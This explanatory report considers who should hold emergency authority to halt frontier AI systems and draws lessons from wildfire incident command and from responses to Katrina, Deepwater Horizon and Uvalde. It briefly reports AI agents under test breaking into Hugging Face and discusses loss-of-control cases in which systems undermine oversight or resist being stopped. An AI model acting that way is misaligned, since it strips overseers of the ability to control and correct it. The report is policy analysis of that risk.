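# Pre-delegated emergency authority and incident command as models for AI crisis response

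## Emergency authority and the problem of slow collective decisions about AI

Emergency authority is a power to give binding orders that applies only in a crisis. A fire officer, for example, can order everyone out of an office block during a fire but not on an ordinary day. Governments usually define such powers in advance, in statutes, plans and standing orders. By autumn 2026, people were considering such powers for AI too. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, observe that lawmakers want AI "kill switches", but that it remains unclear who would use one, what it would turn off and what would justify using it.

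The systems at issue come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many now work as agents that run code, move files, use online accounts and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When such a system causes serious harm, or seems about to, someone may have to issue a halt order, an order to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down the system.

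### Who oversees an AI system in normal times

Day to day, the people best placed to stop an advanced AI system work for the company that runs it. Engineers watch how the system behaves, managers decide what to release, and a board of directors is responsible for the company. Large developers also have safety committees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

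Some decisions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, need approval from both its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that this applies when the company decides to proceed partly because a model adds little to the risk that other models already pose. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

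OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a plan for responding to safety incidents. The process starts with a warning, which may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams investigate and contain the problem, and the company determines whether the law requires it to report the incident.

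Regulators and courts can also intervene from outside the company. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, examines the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include a way to stop them, and requires organisations that use the systems to suspend them when they have reason to suspect certain risks. It does not settle who may order a suspension or on what evidence. In the United States, Perez finds no AI-specific law that grants the power to halt a running system, so officials must use general powers or go to a judge.

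People who design oversight divide power among several overseers because any one of them can be wrong or want the wrong thing. A product manager may discount a warning because a launch is due. A safety officer may misread a test. A minister may want to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. A second overseer with different information and interests may catch the error, and someone with bad motives has to persuade or deceive more people.

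This protection covers mistaken stops as well as mistaken releases. Perez notes that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, and shutting down an AI service that hospitals and banks depend on could do far more damage. But the protection depends on how much the overseers differ from one another, because five executives who read the same dashboard and own the same shares will tend to make the same mistakes.

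### What shared oversight costs in a crisis

When several people must approve a decision about an AI model, slow agreement is fairly safe before release. If they cannot agree, the model is not released, and the developer loses time and revenue. Once a system is running and doing harm, the same rule can be dangerous, because the harm continues until the overseers agree to act.

Some of the delay comes from convening the members, because someone has to reach them, explain what has happened and persuade them that the evidence is real. Courts and agencies need longer because someone must first assemble the record they act on. Perez concludes that existing institutions can stop systems once the harm is visible, but do much worse with catastrophes that unfold too fast for a court or agency to build that record.

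*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could both swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, even though this sounds like the simplest way to stop one. If private firms declined to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

National governments also send crises to committees. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which participants faced a "robot insurgency". They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response. The president or an agency would still have to turn that recommendation into an order.

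Vetoes add to the delay. A stop that needs everyone's consent must wait for the most reluctant member, and an absent member can delay it just as a hostile one would. With AI agents, a company may hold a veto in practice that no rule gives it. Different companies may train the model, run the agent, rent out the computers and supply the accounts through which the agent acts. Each can stop its own part, but as Perez points out, the activity may continue elsewhere.

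Members of a group also tend to wait for one another to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an example Perez recounts, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, early on February 27, 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and none pressed the marked stop button, though any of them was allowed to. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

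One terrible case does not establish a general rule, and broader evidence suggests that bystanders usually help. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage by Philpot and colleagues, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But the study did not measure whether they intervened in time. A street fight is also obvious to everyone who sees it, while an AI incident may at first look like an odd line in a log file. A committee member who sees that line can reasonably assume that somebody better informed is already dealing with it.

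Vague thresholds make that supposition easier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that the industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, every overseer can decide that it is too early to respond.

### Delegation, pre-delegation, succession and automation

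Organisations have several ways of speeding up a decision by arranging it beforehand, and people often confuse them.

Ordinary delegation gives a subordinate a power for everyday use. A manager might let an engineer withdraw a faulty software update at any time without asking. Pre-delegation also grants authority in advance, but the holder may use it only if stated conditions occur. Plans for keeping a government running through a disaster use pre-delegation. In the State of Oklahoma's *Continuity of Operations* guidance, for example, pre-determined delegations generally take effect when something disrupts the normal channels of direction, and lapse when those channels return.

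An order of succession sets out who takes over if the head of an agency dies or cannot be reached. The *Federal Continuity Directive*, which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote for federal departments, requires each order to list at least three positions, by title rather than name. It also calls for a successor who works far from headquarters, where possible. But a successor inherits only the powers the office already had. If a chief executive needs the board's consent to shut down a model, their successor needs it too.

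With an automatic cut-off, nobody decides during the emergency itself. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers exercise their judgement beforehand, when they choose what to measure and the limit at which the process stops.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes automatic cut-offs for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, where disconnecting the systems ends the problem. Against a system that actively works to defeat its controllers, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of escalating steps that people deliberately authorise, because an adversary adapts to its opponents' actions. If that is right, automation reduces the number of decisions that need a person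 with emergency authority, but the hardest decisions still need one.

### The five terms of a grant

Any grant of emergency authority has to settle who holds it, what triggers it, what its scope is, when it expires and how it is reviewed. The table shows how a town council might settle each point if it let its fire service order evacuations, next to what FEMA requires when a federal agency delegates authority in writing.

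| Term | What it settles | The town's fire officer | Written delegation under FEMA's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may give the order | The senior fire officer at the scene | The official who receives the authority, preferably by job title |
| Trigger | What must be true before anyone may use the authority | The officer reasonably believes that fire, smoke or gas endangers people inside | The circumstances in which the delegation takes effect |
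| Scope | Which acts the holder may order, and against whom | Order everyone out and bar re-entry, but not search the offices or close other businesses | The powers, their exceptions and limits, and whether the holder may pass them on |
| Expiry | When the authority or the order lapses | When the officer declares the building safe, or after 24 hours unless the council renews the order | How long the delegation lasts and what ends it |
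| Review | Who examines the decision afterwards | A panel from outside the fire service | Periodic review of the delegation document, but not of decisions under it |

Because of the missing item in the last column, an agency could follow the federal rules on delegation exactly and still have no one assigned to ask whether an order was right, other than the person who gave it.

The terms also depend on one another. A town can accept a loose trigger, such as a smell of gas, because it only allows the officer to send people outside for an hour. If the same smell allowed the officer to close the business for a year, the council would want far better evidence. Likewise, cutting one suspicious AI agent off from the internet for an hour calls for much less proof than withdrawing a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

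### What counts as loss of control

The most commonly discussed trigger for AI is loss of control, broadly a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's effective control. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be.

Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in arguably fits RAND's definition but not the Report's, because Hugging Face was able to stop it.

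Other definitions are broader. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI uses nearly the same wording and adds autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Gruetzemacher notes that other loss-of-control response plans use broader definitions, but adopts the narrow one to focus on catastrophes.

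The narrow definition makes a poor trigger for emergency authority because a halt order has lost much of its value by the time regaining control has become extremely difficult. The broad definition is also weak because people can argue for a long time about whether oversight was "adequate".

The loss-of-control scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* involve AI systems that actively undermine oversight. In misuse, by contrast, a person directs a system to do harm, for example by having it write malicious software. In an ordinary malfunction, a system does its job badly. The report gives fabricated legal citations and flawed computer code as examples. These categories can overlap, since a person might instruct a system to escape control.

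The distinction affects what a halt order has to do. Blocking an account may end a case of misuse, and withdrawing a product may end a malfunction. With loss of control, the system itself may resist. Perez argues that stopping it then requires controls that the agent cannot alter or get around, such as revoking the passwords and digital keys it uses to act. Early in an incident, however, responders may not know which kind they face. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. A trigger that requires a diagnosis first could delay an order that would be right in all three cases.

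### The question of a single decision-maker

Should a company or a government name one person in advance to give halt orders to AI systems, and under what limits? The alternatives are to leave the decision with the bodies that now share oversight, give it to a smaller group with a faster voting rule, or rely more on automatic cut-offs.

How much a named person would help depends on what is missing when nobody stops a harmful system. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported AI incidents, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of these, no stop occurred. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the reason varied with the kind of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for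 agents, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. The proportions are rough because the coding involves judgements about what might have happened, but they suggest that assigning authority would help most with the first group, and that agents also need a stop mechanism that works.

Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. They note that in two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

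## The incident command system: how one person is put in charge for a time

For about half a century, American firefighters have used the incident command system (ICS), the standard US scheme for running an emergency response under one temporary chain of command. The incident commander is in charge of the response to one incident until someone relieves them or the incident ends. The same person may spend the rest of the year driving a fire engine or managing part of a forest.

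### The fires of 1970

Between September 22 and October 4, 1970, seventeen large wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people. *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980) reports that federal, state, county and local fire services cooperated well throughout. But nobody had an up-to-date picture of all the fires, so it was hard to decide where to send the next engine or aircraft. Agencies used different radio frequencies, terms and command structures. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System* adds that lines of authority were unclear, and that unclear or missing objectives were probably the worst problem.

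Congress paid for research that at first emphasised mapping fires from the air. Forest Service researchers and the local fire agencies soon concluded that they also had to change how they planned and coordinated their work. Their programme, FIRESCOPE, began in 1972 and brought together the Forest Service, two California state agencies, and four city and county fire departments. It produced ICS, which organises the people at one incident, and a separate coordination system for dividing scarce crews and equipment among several incidents.

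Under the design, each agency keeps its legal responsibility and full command authority inside its own jurisdiction unless it expressly agrees otherwise, explains Chase, who helped run the programme. Chase admits that the partners never agreed on some details, such as the radio system, but they did accept common terminology and a single ICS organisation for each incident. Chase also argued that they had to use ICS on small, everyday incidents, because otherwise firefighters would have to learn two systems and switch between them just as a fire was getting bigger.

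FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* dates the agreement on common terms and procedures to 1976. The Los Angeles Fire Department adopted ICS in 1978, and in 1981 the Forest Service approved its use throughout the service by 1985. By then fire departments were also using it for emergencies other than fires.

In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security made ICS part of the National Incident Management System, a national standard for handling emergencies. *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007) explains that all federal responders had to adopt ICS, as did state and local responders who received federal emergency money, although there was little evidence on how well it worked outside firefighting. Federal agencies must still use the national system under a statute and a presidential directive, both cited in the Department of the Interior's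 *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026).

### Who takes command, and how the organisation grows

The first person to reach a wildfire who holds any level of incident commander qualification takes command of it. Under the National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), that person is responsible for all efforts to put the fire out, up to the level of their qualification, until a commander qualified for that fire relieves them. If the fire exceeds their qualification before then, they must keep managing what they can until a replacement arrives. This rule makes one person responsible for acting, whereas no rule made stopping the Somerville escalator any one rider's job.

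Agencies grade wildfires by complexity, from type 5, the simplest, to type 1. A type 5 fire needs two to six firefighters and is often over within hours. Commanders qualify for particular levels under national standards, and these qualifications matter more than rank in a person's ordinary job. A forest supervisor, who runs a national forest, does not direct the crews at a fire there. A senior manager who arrives without the right qualification does not take over from the engine captain in command. Senior officials influence the response mainly through the authority they grant the commander, which they can also take back.

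The commander starts out responsible for five functions:

- **Command** sets the objectives and directs the whole response.
- **Operations** does the work in the field, such as fighting the fire and rescuing people.
- **Planning** gathers information, predicts what the fire will do and prepares plans.
- **Logistics** supplies food, fuel, radios and places to sleep.
- **Finance** keeps track of the money.

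At a small fire, one person may do several of these jobs. As the fire grows, the commander assigns them to section chiefs, and closes the sections when they are no longer needed.

ICS also limits each supervisor's span of control, the number of people who report to them, usually to between three and seven. When a fire needs more people than that, the commander adds a layer of supervisors. Five engines might form a strike team under one leader, several strike teams might form a division, and several divisions might form a branch. Everyone still has one supervisor, which protects crews from contradictory orders.

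Work proceeds in operational periods, which often last a day or less. For each period the commander approves an incident action plan, which sets out who will do what and the objectives, such as keeping the fire west of a highway until the next morning. Small fires need only a spoken plan. For the two most complex types of fire, the National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Management and Response* (2023) required a written plan for every period. The largest of those fires could involve more than 1,000 people. Because each plan covers a short time, the commander has to reconsider the objectives regularly, even if nobody complains.

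Command passes from one person to another at a set time. When a larger team comes to take over, the local commander stays in charge until local staff have briefed the newcomers, the responsible official has signed a delegation of authority, and everyone has agreed on a time for the handover. Where possible, the handover happens at the start of an operational period. The teams announce it over the command radio channels so everyone working on the fire knows whose orders to follow.

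As the fire dies down, the commander releases crews and equipment, a process called demobilisation. The team itself cannot leave until it has handed command back. The responsible official approves the date and time, and the handover plan covers the remaining work, local hazards, supplies and any outstanding payments.

### The letter that gives a commander authority

Being qualified to manage a wildfire doesn't give someone the legal power to do so. That power comes from the body responsible for the land or the emergency. The agency administrator, who represents that body, is the official in charge of the area, such as a park superintendent, forest supervisor or Tribal chairperson.

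On Interior Department land, the authority passes down through several people. In January 2026 the Secretary of the Interior created the U.S. Wildland Fire Service and authorized its director to carry out the department's wildfire work. Under the service's *USWFS Authorities/Actions* (2026), the director assigns the power to order firefighting resources and spend money to senior officials and local fire chiefs. They can pass it on in writing, but only to a qualified incident commander or a duty officer for fire operations.

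Some administrators pre-delegate authority by signing a letter before a fire starts, because nobody has time to draft one in the first minutes. Shasta-Trinity National Forest's *Delegation of Authority for Type 3, 4 and 5 Incidents* (2025) is a standing letter that the supervisor of the northern California forest signed in April 2025. It gives commanders of small and medium-sized incidents "full authority and responsibility to supervise initial and/or extended attack activities".

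Most of the letter lists limits and duties. A type 3 commander may approve replacement items costing up to $500 each, but needs someone else's approval for more expensive ones. Commanders may not sign agreements to bring in additional firefighting resources. In wilderness areas, they need permission to use fire retardant unless approved response cards already allow it, and they need approval from the regional forester, a more senior official, to use bulldozers. But if lives may be in danger, the commander can override restrictions that protect natural and cultural resources.

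Commanders on the Shasta-Trinity also have to keep the agency administrator informed, file a fire report and notify a specialist if retardant lands in the wrong place. They must ask for a higher level of oversight when a risk assessment, or intuition alone, suggests they need it.

A team that takes over a large fire gets its own letter of delegation. The National Interagency Fire Center's one-page template, *Delegation of Authority*, gives the commander full authority over the personnel, equipment and spending directly associated with the incident. It makes the commander accountable to the administrators who sign it, and the commander also signs to accept. Other guidance from the center describes the delegation as "mutually acceptable", which gives the commander a chance to object to unclear or unworkable instructions before taking charge.

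The 2026 standards recommend much more detail than the template contains. Under these standards, administrators should state measurable objectives, constraints, the exact time of the handover and their own role in managing the incident. They should also explain how they will review the response with the commander, and appoint an adviser to oversee the business side.

Administrators also keep control of the broad strategy. Once a fire escapes the first attempt to stop it, they must publish a decision that covers the strategy, the risks and the estimated cost. They normally reassess it at least every 14 days, and must publish a new one if the fire spreads beyond the planning area or costs look likely to exceed the estimate. The commander has considerable freedom in fighting the fire, but only within the current decision and the delegation.

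Senior officials can rearrange their own powers without changing who commands at the fire. In August 2026 the chief of the Forest Service consolidated the agency's fire and aviation authorities under one deputy chief. Fire organisation at the forest level would stay the same, according to the announcement carried by Sierra Wave.

### Unified command

A forest supervisor can delegate only the forest's own authority, which does not cover another agency's territory if a fire spreads there. The agencies may then form a unified command, an ICS arrangement in which they set objectives jointly and each keeps its legal authority. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, each agency designates its own commander, and the commanders work from one command post, approve common objectives and issue one action plan. The organisation below them is much the same as it would be under a single commander, with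 one chief for each section.

Single and unified command differ most when people disagree. A single commander might decide to give up one valley to save another. Under unified command, the county's commander would also have to approve that objective, and might refuse because the county's residents live in the first valley. Under FEMA's definition, nobody has a casting vote. Unified command therefore leaves every agency's powers intact but keeps some of the delay of shared decisions.

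Moynihan explains that a single commander suits incidents where jurisdiction and responsibilities are clear, while unified command suits those that involve several jurisdictions or agencies with different tasks. A fire that crosses a boundary can still have a single commander who draws authority from both agencies. The 2026 standards direct neighbouring agencies to coordinate on a joint delegation of authority, and the template has room for two administrators to sign.

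Groups also make the decisions that affect several fires. If three fires need the same aircraft, a multi-agency coordination group can decide which fire gets it first. The group's members have authority to commit their own agencies' resources and money, but the group does not direct the teams at the fires. A commander can therefore decide how to use an aircraft at a fire without having the final say on whether that fire gets it.

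### One wildfire, from first engine to national team and back

Suppose lightning starts a fire in the Shasta-Trinity National Forest. It grows into a major wildfire, crosses onto land that a state agency protects, and then shrinks. The table shows how command might pass from one person to another.

| Stage | Who holds command | By what instrument |
|---|---|---|
| First engine arrives | The engine captain, a qualified type 5 commander | The forest's standing letter |
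| Fire escapes the first attack | A local type 3 commander, after relieving the captain | The same standing letter, alongside a newly published decision on strategy |
| National team arrives and receives its briefing | Still the type 3 commander | The standing letter, until the agreed handover time |
| National team takes over | The team's commander | A letter for this fire, which the forest's administrator and the commander both sign |
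| Fire crosses onto state-protected land | The team's commander alone, or jointly with a state commander | A joint delegation for one commander, or separate authority from each agency under unified command |
| Fire shrinks and the team leaves | A local type 3 or type 4 commander | The standing letter again, after an approved transfer of command |
| Fire is out | Nobody | No active assignment; the standing letter remains ready for the next fire |

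The engine captain can start work at once because the forest supervisor has already signed the standing letter. The national team's letter takes longer to prepare, but the administrator can tailor it to the fire with instructions about particular towns, roads or habitats. The type 3 commander remains in charge during this preparation and until the agreed handover time, even if the incoming team includes people who have run far larger fires.

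Some agencies write the return of command into the original letter, so local officials can settle how they will get it back before they hand it over. RVFCA's *Delegation Of Authority* (2021), a template from southern Oregon for bringing in a state team, calls for a process to end the delegation and return command to the county or local agencies.

### How incident command settles the five terms of a grant

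ICS settles who holds the authority more firmly than it settles the other four terms of a grant. At any moment one identifiable person is in command, or an identifiable group under unified command. Interior's rules reinforce this for the officials above the commander by normally allowing only one person at a time to be designated to act in a given post.

The conditions for taking command are loose by comparison. On the Shasta-Trinity, a commander needs an incident, the right qualification and a proper assignment, but nobody has to declare an emergency first. That is reasonable for wildfires, since people can usually recognise one and sending an engine to a false alarm does little harm. People are less likely to recognise an AI incident, and responding to a false alarm is more likely to do harm.

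A delegation mainly gives the commander control over the people, equipment and money committed to the response. It does not automatically include power over residents, landowners or businesses. On Interior Department land, for instance, a commander may have to ask the agency that manages the land to close a dangerous area to the public. The closest AI equivalent would be a company putting one of its own engineers in charge of its staff and systems during an incident. A government official would need legal authority from outside ICS to order that company to shut down a model.

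A commander's role on a particular fire ends when someone relieves them or the incident is over, but the Shasta-Trinity letter has no end date and "expires when further superseded". The Wildland Fire Service requires assignments on Interior land to have an end date or an end condition, yet it accepts "until superseded or revoked" as a condition. Officials can revoke an assignment at any time by written notice, but if they forget about it, it can continue indefinitely. The 2023 standards were stricter for one agency, the Bureau of Land Management, whose district managers had to issue written delegations to local commanders every year before the fire season.

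The agency administrator gives the commander a written performance evaluation before the team leaves. A final version should follow within 60 days, once the administrator can assess matters such as claims and payments. The administrator judges the team mainly against the delegation, the published decision and other documented instructions. This can reveal whether the commander exceeded their authority or spent money badly, but it is less likely to reveal errors in the instructions, because the administrator is usually the one who gave them.

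## What after-action reports and field studies show about incident command

An agency administrator's evaluation covers one team at one fire. To judge incident command as a method, researchers rely mostly on after-action reports, in which agencies and commissions explain what was planned, what happened and why, and on a few field studies. *An Analysis of the Incident Command System* (Chang, 2015) found that most publications on ICS argue about its merits and that few use data. Chang also noticed that supporters tend to describe emergencies that fire departments handle every day, while critics tend to describe catastrophes such as Hurricane Andrew and Hurricane Katrina. Both groups may be right about the events they studied.

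### Where incident command has worked

*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined the use of ICS in nine US disasters. Federal Urban Search and Rescue task forces, which look for people trapped in collapsed buildings, took part in all nine. ICS worked best when responders already belonged to a community, were used to the tasks they faced, and saw few new groups and improvised arrangements emerge around them. The researchers called ICS a partial solution and predicted that the federal attempt to make it the basis of all disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

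The conditions are specific enough to compare with other cases, although nine disasters of this kind cannot show how often ICS works. Moynihan examined two California wildfires that reached towns, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the 2001 attack on the Pentagon and Hurricane Katrina. To compare the same factors across cases, Moynihan used software to code the after-action reports, interviews and testimony from each incident.

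The results largely agree with those of Buck and colleagues. ICS worked better when responders had a limited number of tasks, a small area to cover and some time to work. It also helped if the number of organisations stayed manageable, the main agencies were capable and well funded, and the responders knew ICS and one another. Several of these conditions are features of the crisis itself, so nobody can arrange them in advance.

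Even firefighters, who invented ICS, have struggled to plan and organize quickly enough to keep up with a fire. The Laguna fire of 1993 burned an average of 45 acres a minute over its first six hours. During southern California's fires of 2003, plans rarely stayed valid for more than six hours. In one of them, the Cedar fire, San Diego's plans were out of date before the city's fire department had assembled enough commanders to carry them out.

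Some crews in the 2003 fires therefore acted without orders. A review for the Forest Service distinguished this "independent action", which served the leaders' goals when no working command existed, from "freelancing", which was unguided and possibly dangerous. Experienced commanders accepted that independent action was sometimes unavoidable, but they worried that crews who had managed alone would be reluctant to rejoin a command they thought had failed them.

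In the two terrorist attacks, responders had a small, accessible site and more help than they could use. In Oklahoma City, Fire Chief Gary Marrs, the police chief, the mayor and the senior FBI agent met soon after the explosion and agreed that Marrs would be the incident commander. The FBI ran the criminal investigation alongside the rescue and accepted that the rescue came first. FEMA at first wanted control, but Attorney General Janet Reno ordered it to assist.

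At the Pentagon, James Schwartz, an assistant chief in the Arlington County Fire Department, took command within minutes. When the department's chief arrived, he left Schwartz in charge because Schwartz had managed incidents more recently. Schwartz knew that so many agencies would eventually need a unified command, but thought events in the first hours were moving too fast for one. He commanded alone until the evening, then called the main agencies together to explain how they would share decisions. He later said that federal agencies "would have driven a truck through" any gap in command.

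ICS did not select either commander. Moynihan points out that responders are supposed to be loyal to the command structure but that the system does not specify who will lead it. In Oklahoma City, four people, three of whom regularly played golf together, quickly decided who would lead.

The Pentagon attack also allows a rare comparison between fire departments from Virginia and Washington, D.C., which all knew ICS and had instructions to report to a set-up point near the building. The Virginia crews did so and joined Schwartz's organisation. The Washington crews did not stop there and in effect formed their own command. According to Moynihan, this was because the Virginia departments had worked closely with Arlington's and the Washington department had not. A single day's events cannot rule out other explanations, but knowing ICS was clearly not enough to bring the Washington crews under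 Schwartz's command.

### Hurricane Katrina

When Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, ICS had been national policy for about a year. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic supplies.

The federal government had enough appointed leaders, but their roles conflicted in practice. Under its response plan, a Federal Coordinating Officer commanded the federal response together with a state counterpart. A Principal Federal Official was supposed to observe for the Department of Homeland Security without making operational decisions. The first person in that job, FEMA director Michael Brown, tried to bypass the head of the department and deal directly with the White House. His successor, Admiral Thad Allen, set up a separate command and made operational decisions. The conflict ended only when Allen also took over the coordinating officer's job in all three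 affected states.

The military had a third command, led by Lieutenant General Russel Honoré. He took requests from local governments and acted on them without coordinating with the main federal field office. The Defense Department held that the president and the secretary of defense were the only civilians who could command its forces.

*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a House of Representatives select committee, describes similar confusion on the ground at the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium where thousands of people took shelter. National Guard officers who ran security there told the committee that the police were in charge and the Guard was supporting them. The senior police officer at the stadium said the opposite. A FEMA official who arrived two days after the storm found "nobody in charge, and no unified command". The Guard and the police were in the same building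 and could talk face to face, so broken radios do not explain their disagreement.

Between 6,000 and 7,000 people gathered on dry ground at a highway interchange known as the Cloverleaf. State police officials who had been there could not say who was in command or which agency had opened the medical station. At the city's convention centre, nobody tried to set up a command until four days after the storm.

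The storm also destroyed places where officials had planned to work. Waveland, Mississippi, lost every public building. New Orleans abandoned its emergency operations centre after water reached City Hall and the backup generator. The centre in Louisiana's state capital survived, but about 200 people crowded into a main room meant for 50.

The storm hit Alabama less severely, and the state kept its centres running and tracked local requests in a shared database. When police in Mobile asked for search-and-rescue vehicles on the night of the storm, the state closed the request in a little over an hour. Alabama worked under the same national policy as its neighbours, which suggests that the scale of the damage explains much of the failure elsewhere.

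In Louisiana, appointing commanders did not produce a single command, because officials disagreed about whose decisions took priority. That experience led Florida officials to name their own governor as incident commander when Hurricane Wilma approached later that year, so that no federal official could take the role.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Katrina, the federal government put one person in charge of its response to an oil spill. The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on April 20, 2010, killed 11 workers and left a well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Federal law allowed the government to direct the clean-up and made BP, the company responsible for the well, pay for it. On May 1 the government announced that Thad Allen, who had sorted out the federal command after the hurricane, would be National Incident Commander.

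*Deep Water*, the January 2011 report of the presidential commission that investigated the spill, describes how governors and local leaders in Louisiana resented their place in the response. After a hurricane, the states lead and the federal government supports them, but the law on oil spills puts federal officials in charge. State and local leaders were used to the hurricane arrangement, and they complained to the press and the president about federal control.

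The dispute over sand barriers shows how much that pressure could influence a named commander's decisions. Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, wanted to build long walls of sand offshore to catch the oil. Federal experts doubted that the state could finish them in time to do much good. Allen at first agreed that BP should pay for one section as a trial. A few days later, after Louisiana's leaders had pressed their case with President Obama in person, Allen approved payment for all six sections. The commission concluded that the barriers had cost more than $200 million and caught very little oil.

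BP was influential because it had the ships, underwater robots and engineers needed to close a well a mile below the surface, and the government had nothing comparable. Allen could give the company orders, but at first federal officials had little ability to judge its plans. That improved when the government brought in its own scientists, led by the energy secretary, Steven Chu. When BP shut a new cap on the well in July, Allen treated the closure as a test and extended his permission a day at a time while the scientists looked for signs of a leak underground.

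Allen's appointment gave the public and BP one person who could answer for federal decisions. It did not protect those decisions from politicians with access to the president, and it could not give him the technical knowledge he needed to supervise the company. An official with the power to halt an AI system would have a similar problem if only the developer's engineers knew how to stop it safely.

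### Uvalde

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. In July, an investigative committee of the Texas House of Representatives reported that 376 law enforcement officers had gone to the school. A team entered the classroom and killed the gunman more than 70 minutes after the first officers arrived.

The school district had a written plan for such an attack that put the chief of its small police department in control of everyone who responded. The chief, Pete Arredondo, had helped write the plan and was among the first officers in the building. He told the committee that he was acting as one of the responding officers, had not considered himself the incident commander, and assumed that somebody outside had taken charge.

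Arredondo had gone in without his radios, and nobody set up an effective command post. He treated the gunman as a barricaded suspect, which would have given officers time to clear other classrooms and look for keys. Meanwhile, children were calling the emergency number from inside the room, but news of the calls did not reach everyone who needed it. Many officers believed Arredondo was in command. The committee also criticised other agencies, some far larger and better equipped than the school police, because none of their senior officers stepped in or offered to take over. A US Justice Department review in January 2024 likewise found that leaders from several agencies had shown little urgency about setting up a command.

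By naming a commander, the Uvalde plan may even have made things worse. If it had named nobody, a senior officer from another agency might have felt freer to take charge. Instead, officers could assume that someone was already in command, much as the riders in Somerville could assume that someone else would stop the escalator. The plan did not ensure that the commander had accepted the role, or that others would notice if he had not. Wildfire teams reduce this risk by announcing changes of command over the radio.

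The officers also needed a commander less than their long wait suggests. Since the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, American police training has taught the first officers at a school shooting to go after the gunman immediately, without waiting for a leader or a specialist team. Both reviews concluded that the officers should have followed that rule. In some emergencies, then, a standing instruction that everyone knows can be more effective than a person with authority to decide.

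### Did the responders fail, or did the system?

Defenders of ICS often attribute such failures to responders who did not know the system or used only parts of it. The response to Katrina is good evidence for this explanation. Louisiana brought in consultants to teach its officials ICS only after the storm had struck. A senior FEMA official in the state told investigators, "If people don't understand ICS, we can't do ICS." A national exercise that April had revealed similar confusion at every level of government.

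Training also seems to have helped elsewhere. In the 2003 California fires, agencies that had trained even their front-line crews in ICS were more effective before and after a unified command was established. Arlington's fire department had used ICS on small emergencies for years, as FIRESCOPE's designers had recommended.

Seibel (2016), an assistant fire chief in Kentucky, turns this into a general defence of ICS in *Missing the Mark*. He argues that nobody can properly judge ICS until responders have learned it and are applying it adequately. Seibel thinks taking a course is not enough, because adults learn this kind of skill from instructors and colleagues, and the standard online courses provide neither. *Lessons learned the hard way* (Wilson, 2013) reports that more than five million people had completed the introductory online course by April 2013.

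Seibel may well be right about the courses, but if a successful response is the only sign of adequate training, any failure can be blamed on inadequate training and no result can count against ICS. A fair test would define adequate training beforehand, find responders who meet the definition, and see whether they do better than others.

Bailey (2016), in *The Efficacy of Incident Management Teams and Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks*, comes closest to such a test. Incident management teams are groups that train together to run ICS at large incidents. Bailey surveyed about 125 responders in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska about the biggest response they had recently worked on, and compared members of these teams with people who had come together just for that response. About 81 percent of the team members had taken courses for their specific position, compared with about 10 percent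 of the others.

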